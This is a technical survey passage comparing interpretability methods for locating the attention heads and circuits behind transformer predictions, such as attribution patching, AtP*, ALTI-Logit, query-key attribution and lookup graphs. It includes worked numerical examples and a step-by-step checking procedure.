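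One study tested which routes explain the effect of induction heads on the loss of a two-layer model without MLP layers. The routes in the standard account, where a previous-token head feeds an induction head's keys, explained only 28.2% of that effect. Adding first-layer heads that attend to their own position raised this to 48.6%, and allowing matches on several recent tokens raised it to 55.2%. One induction head also repeated words that tend to recur, whatever came before them. Including the routes for that behaviour raised the figure to 73.5%.

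A high percentage shows that the chosen routes are sufficient, but not that the list is complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a majority vote among identical components. With five components, any three reproduce the result, so an explanation that omits the other two would still pass the test.

### Gradients in place of separate runs

Patching every component separately becomes expensive when the components are small. According to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, a prompt of 1,024 tokens gives 2.7 billion neuron activations to test in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. Attribution patching (AtP) estimates all the effects at once from a gradient. If $Y$ is the logit difference, the estimated effect of replacing a head's output $h$ with $h'$ is

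$$(h'-h)\cdot\frac{\partial Y}{\partial h}.$$

If no later component responded to the head and the final scale were frozen, the gradient would be the answer's direction $g$, and the formula would give the direct effect. AtP can therefore be seen as a projection onto a direction that also accounts for how later layers respond to small changes. It takes two forward passes (ordinary runs of the model) and one backward pass (which computes the gradients). *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) points out that AtP is the same as "input times gradient", an older way of explaining neural networks.

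The gradient describes the effect of small changes, but patching often makes large ones. In the two-head example from the section on heads with scores near zero, head 1 controlled head 2's attention. Replacing head 1's output with its output from the other prompt changed the logit difference from 4 to −4, a change of −8. The gradient predicts a change of only about −4, because head 2 already puts 90% of its attention on "Mary" and a small change to its query barely affects that percentage.

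Kramár and colleagues correct this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for what follows. In the example, the weight on "Mary" falls by 0.8 and the weight on "John" rises by 0.8. The logit difference changes by 5 per unit of weight on "Mary" and by −5 per unit on "John", so the estimate is −0.8 × 5 + 0.8 × (−5) = −8, which is correct. But the correction applies only to the scores of queries and keys, so it would show that head 2's query matters, while the estimate for head 1's own output would still be too small.

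#### When direct and indirect effects cancel

A small error in the gradient can hide a head whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a head adds 1.00 to the logit difference and a later layer removes 0.90 in response, so the total effect is 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the amount removed by 10%, giving 0.99, the estimated total effect is only 0.01.

The second correction, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer. It then adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. In a 24-layer model, blocking the layer that cancels the head gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the head's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 22 gives 0.01. The average is therefore 1.22/23, or about 0.05. This is still below the true effect but five times the uncorrected estimate, so the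 head moves up the list of candidates for proper patching. The individual estimates also show which layer cancels the head.

AtP with both corrections is called AtP\*. In tests on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plain AtP found important components with less compute than every alternative Kramár and colleagues tried, and AtP\* missed fewer of them. The evidence that cancellation caused the misses is mixed. Of the three neurons that GradDrop helped most in one test, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects. The third had no direct effect, so its miss must have had another cause, perhaps cancellation between two indirect routes. Cancellation also varied from prompt to prompt, which made GradDrop less useful for averages over many prompts. For attention on a set of prompts, Kramár and colleagues recommend using only the query and key correction.

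#### Two copies of the same information

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes self-repair inside a single head. Let $s_j$ be the head's attention score for position $j$, $A_j$ the resulting weight, and $\gamma_j$ the slope of the model's output with respect to that weight. Then

$$\frac{\partial Y}{\partial s_j} = A_j\sum_{k\ne j}A_k(\gamma_j-\gamma_k).$$

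If the head divides its attention between two positions that hold the same information, their slopes are equal and the gradient is zero, because lowering one score moves attention to the other copy. Recomputing the softmax wouldn't help, since the actual effect of changing one score is also almost zero. The two positions have to change together, or the method has to account for their interaction, as the paper proposes.

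### Carrying contributions back to the input words

ALTI-Logit answers a different question, namely how much each input word contributed to the prediction. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, first split each attention layer's contribution to a logit by source position, like the split used earlier for single heads. Because each position comes to mix information from several words, they estimate the proportions layer by layer and multiply them together to get a matrix $M$, whose entry $M_{js}$ is the share of position $j$ that came from input word $s$. The contribution of word $s$ through one layer is

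$$\sum_j(\text{logit contribution from position }j)\,M_{js}.$$

In the paper's example, two positions contribute 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the first and a quarter of the second, so it receives 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6.

The method agreed better with grammatical evidence than the gradient and word-deletion methods in the same comparison. For "A report about the Impressionists has", it credited "report", the word that makes "has" correct instead of "have". Accounting for mixing helped most when the relevant word was far from the prediction.

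The proportions describe what information attention moved, but not why heads attended where they did. An S-inhibition head would count only for the information it mixes from the second "John" into the final position, not for directing the name movers. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) addresses this by carrying a target direction back through a head's queries and keys as well as its values. It uses the derivative of the softmax, so it would also underestimate head 1 in the example above.

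### Query-key attribution

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) explains why a head attends where it does. The group's earlier attribution graphs showed how features influence one another during a single run. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that usually has a recognisable meaning, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". The graphs held attention weights fixed, so they could show that "Sally" came from an earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word.

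To fill this gap, they use sparse autoencoders, networks trained to express the residual stream as a sum of a few features. At position $i$, the stream is $\sum_m a_m f_m + b + \varepsilon_i$, where $f_m$ is a feature's direction, $a_m$ its strength, $b$ a constant and $\varepsilon_i$ whatever the features fail to capture. Position $j$ has a similar sum, with strengths $a'_n$. Putting both sums into the attention score gives

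$$s_{ij}=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\Big(\sum_m a_m f_m+b+\varepsilon_i\Big)^{\!\top} W_Q^\top W_K\Big(\sum_n a'_n f_n+b+\varepsilon_j\Big).$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for every pair of features, plus terms for the constants and errors. The terms add up to the score exactly, once the researcher fixes the scale of any normalisation before the head. A second formula gives each head's share of the link from an earlier feature $f_s$ to a later feature $f_t$:

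$$A_{ij}\,a_s a_t\; f_t\cdot W_O W_V f_s .$$

The second formula identifies the heads that carry a link, and the first explains their attention.

#### Is a banana yellow?

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues traced both answers back through the model.

1. "Yes" depended on a "correct answer" feature, which depended on a feature for plausible properties of things. "No" depended on a feature for false statements, which depended on one for discordant statements.
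2. Both chains led back to much the same kind of features at the word "banana", so a graph with fixed attention couldn't explain the difference.
3. Different heads carried the two links. The researchers call them concordance heads and discordance heads.
4. Query-key attribution showed that the pair "yellow" and "banana" raised the concordance heads' attention scores and lowered the discordance heads'. The pair "red" and "banana" did the reverse.

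In one test, weakening a "yellow" feature and strengthening a "red" one in the heads' queries moved attention from the concordance heads' link to the discordance heads' link and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

The evidence is experiments like this on a handful of prompts, with no benchmark score. To stop the model from completing "Aunt" with "Sally", the researchers had to alter the keys of roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, altering fewer than half as many was enough. They suspect a form of self-repair, in which heads in later layers started attending to "Sally" when the altered heads stopped. If so, the graph of the intact run did not explain the heads that would replace the active ones.

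The method also depends on how well the features describe the stream. In a multiple-choice question, the error terms hid how the model had worked out which option was correct. The method explains attention scores, but each attention weight also depends on the scores at other positions. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) divides the weight itself among components by scaling all the scores up from zero in small steps and adding up each component's effect on the softmax. In the two-head example, this attributes to head 1 the rise in the weight on "Mary" from 0.5 to 0.9, which accounts for the full logit difference of 4.

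### A linear graph of lookups

UNPACK, the method in *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026), traces contributions through heads and MLP layers without gradients, patching or trained features. It treats both as lookups. A head uses attention weights to select what it copies from each position, and an MLP layer uses activations to select which neurons' vectors it writes. UNPACK keeps these selections fixed at their values from the run and passes credit backwards.

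It starts with each component's projection score. A head with credit $I$ divides it among source positions according to what it wrote from each:

$$I_j = I\,\frac{A_{ij}\;\delta\cdot W_OW_Vx_j}{\sum_k A_{ik}\;\delta\cdot W_OW_Vx_k}.$$

At the first step, $\delta$ is the answer's direction. Further back, it is the vector that the attention layer actually wrote. The method then gives a third of $I_j$ to the head's query, a third to its key and a third to its value, and divides each part among the earlier components that supplied it. For the query, the credit of an earlier component that wrote $c$ is

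$$I_{\text{query}}(c)=\frac{I_j}{3}\cdot\frac{(W_Qc)\cdot(W_Kx_j)}{\sum_{c'}(W_Qc')\cdot(W_Kx_j)}.$$

For example, head 2's score of 4 is the sum of 4.5 from "Mary" and −0.5 from "John". A third of the 4.5, or 1.5, goes to the head's query for "Mary". In a larger model, an S-inhibition head that supplied 60% of the attention score for "Mary" would receive 0.9 of the 1.5. The process repeats until all the credit reaches the input words.

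When positive and negative terms nearly cancel, the denominators approach zero and the credit becomes extremely large. UNPACK therefore keeps each denominator at or above 80% of the sum of the terms' absolute values. Without such a limit, its ranking of input words was no better than chance.

#### Tracing the IOI circuit

On 100 IOI prompts, Chen and colleagues started from heads in the middle of the known circuit and ranked the earlier heads that fed them. The table leaves out heads in layer 0.

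| Starting heads | Input | Earlier heads | How often found | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | Queries | S-inhibition | 100% | 1 |
| Name movers | Keys | S-inhibition | 48% | 10 |
| S-inhibition | Values | Duplicate-token | 95% | 1 |
| S-inhibition | Values | Induction | 96% | 2 |
| Induction | Keys | Previous-token | 98% | 3 |

All the links established by path patching rank near the top, and the S-inhibition heads rank much higher for the name movers' queries than for their keys. The strongest route into S-inhibition head 8.6 through its values starts at the second "John" and passes through the first MLP layer. The next two also pass through induction heads 5.5 and 6.9.

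Layer 0 heads receive a lot of credit on any prompt, so leaving them out makes the results look cleaner. A second run on sentences with three different names separates these heads from heads specific to the task. Duplicate-token head 3.0 supplied 4.4% of the S-inhibition heads' credit on IOI prompts but only 0.2% on the other sentences, while head 0.11 supplied 13.9% and 14.4%.

Chen and colleagues also measured how strongly each component affects later attention scores and MLP activations before selection. They then removed the component from the input of all later attention layers or all later MLP layers, and compared their measurements with the resulting damage to the model's predictions. In five Pythia models, the average rank correlation within a layer was 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLP layers. They tested only about five components per layer and chose them to cover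 the whole range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

The credit assigned to input words passed a separate test on 300 sentences. The model's confidence differed by 0.085 on average between blanking out words in order of credit and blanking them out in the reverse order. The difference was 0.084 for the best dedicated method and about zero for a random order.

This credit still doesn't measure a head's effect. The equal thirds are a convention, and adding the same vector to every key would change how the method divides credit among the query's sources without changing the head's attention. When a later component erases what a head wrote, the head receives positive credit directly and some of the eraser's negative credit through the graph. The negative credit can lower the head's total, but its size depends on the head's share of the eraser's input rather than on what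 the eraser would do without the head.

### Signals between pairs of heads

Franco and Crovella trace links between heads using the few directions that account for most of an attention score. If $S$ is this set of directions, $u_k$ the query-side direction and $\sigma_k$ its strength, an earlier head that writes $h$ at the query's position contributes

$$\sum_{k\in S}\sqrt{\sigma_k}\;u_k\cdot h .$$

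Franco and Crovella keep the smallest set of earlier heads that supplies at least 70% of the total, then repeat the process from each head in the set that puts more than half of its attention on one token. Starting from the name movers in GPT-2 small and keeping only the most frequent links, they recovered 69% of the heads in the published circuit, and 52% of the heads they found belonged to it. Some of the others may also contribute to the task, since removing the signal along almost any traced link they tested made the model worse at it. The trace covers only attention heads, and they say it doesn't explore alternative routes.

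### What each method would find

In this table, $L$ is the number of layers. The judgements on erasure and backups are based mainly on how the methods work, since few studies have tested the methods on these cases.

| Method | Upstream head | Erased write | Dormant backup | Passes per prompt or pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection score | No | Overstates it | No | 1 forward |
| Path patching | Yes | Only if the route includes the eraser | No | 2 forward, plus 2 per head and receiver |
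| Attribution patching | Yes, but may underestimate it | Yes, as a small total effect | No | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| AtP\* | Yes | Yes, and can show the layer responsible | At most a hint of its layer | Under 4 forward, $L+1$ backward |
| ALTI-Logit | Only as mixing between words | In part | No | 1 forward |
| Query-key attribution | Yes | Probably, as negative links | No | 1 forward, plus gradients between layers |
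| Lookup graph | Yes | In part | No | 1 forward |
| Sparse signals | Yes | No | No | 1 forward |

Some methods take more work than their number of passes suggests. Query-key attribution needs sparse autoencoders for every layer, which someone has to train first. The lookup graph's calculations after the forward pass grow with the square of the number of layers.

### Why the intact run can't reveal every backup

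The proof in *Conditional Co-Ablation* covers only measurements of one unit at a time, but methods that combine many units can also miss a backup that activates only past a threshold. Suppose the answer's logit is $a+b$, where unit $a$ normally writes 1 and unit $b$ writes $\max(0,\,1-2a)$. Unit $b$ writes 0 in the intact model and would still write 0 if $a$ fell to 0.9. In a second model, unit $n$, which always writes 0, replaces $b$.

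| | Intact logit | Slope with respect to a | Logit without a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with b | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model with n | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two models have the same activations, outputs and gradients on this prompt, so a method that uses only these quantities has to treat b and n alike. The models differ only after a large change to a.

A method that also examines the weights can do a little better. Chen and colleagues' measure of influence before selection would show a strong connection from a to b even though b is inactive. But most strong connections don't lead to a backup, so a strong connection only identifies a candidate to test.

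Gradual backups are easier to detect. If b wrote $1-a$, it would respond to even the smallest change in a, and blocking the gradient through b's layer would raise the estimated effect of a from 0 to 1. The backup heads in GPT-2 small respond gradually as a group, so GradDrop might identify their layers, but it wouldn't identify the individual heads.

The reliable solution is still to remove the main heads first. For the lookup graph, this takes one more forward pass, after which a backup head that has started writing the answer will receive credit.

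### From a ranked list to a tested explanation

A researcher who has ranked heads by projection score can check the list in roughly this order, from cheapest to most expensive.

1. **No further runs.** Split each high score by source position. Use the lookup graph or sparse signals to trace back from the top heads, and add the upstream heads to the list.
2. **One run per comparison prompt.** Repeat the scores on prompts with a different right answer, and the trace on matched prompts without the task. Set aside heads whose output or credit hardly changes.
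3. **One run with the top heads removed together.** Compute the projection scores again and look for possible backups among the heads that rise from near zero. If the answer has no known direction, conditional co-ablation can replace this step at two runs per candidate.
4. **Two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair.** Estimate every head's total effect with attribution patching, using AtP\* if there is only one pair. A low projection score with a large estimate suggests an upstream head. A high score with a small estimate suggests erasure or another form of compensation.
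5. **One run per head.** Patch the heads that rank highest on either list, and record how every later component's projection changes. Repeat with the final scale frozen to separate the effect of normalisation. Patching in the opposite direction as well will reveal interaction effects.
6. **Two runs per head and link.** Use path patching to test specific claims, such as that one head works through another's queries.
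7. **Many runs on random sets.** Patch random groups of the remaining heads to estimate how large an effect the search could have missed. Kramár and colleagues use this to put an upper limit on the effect of any single missed component. The limit doesn't cover two heads that matter only when both are missing.

Step 4 may not be worth doing in a small model. In GPT-2 small, patching every head directly takes only 144 runs per prompt pair and avoids the errors of a gradient approximation. The approximation saves much more computation when researchers want separate results for every head at every position, or for every neuron.
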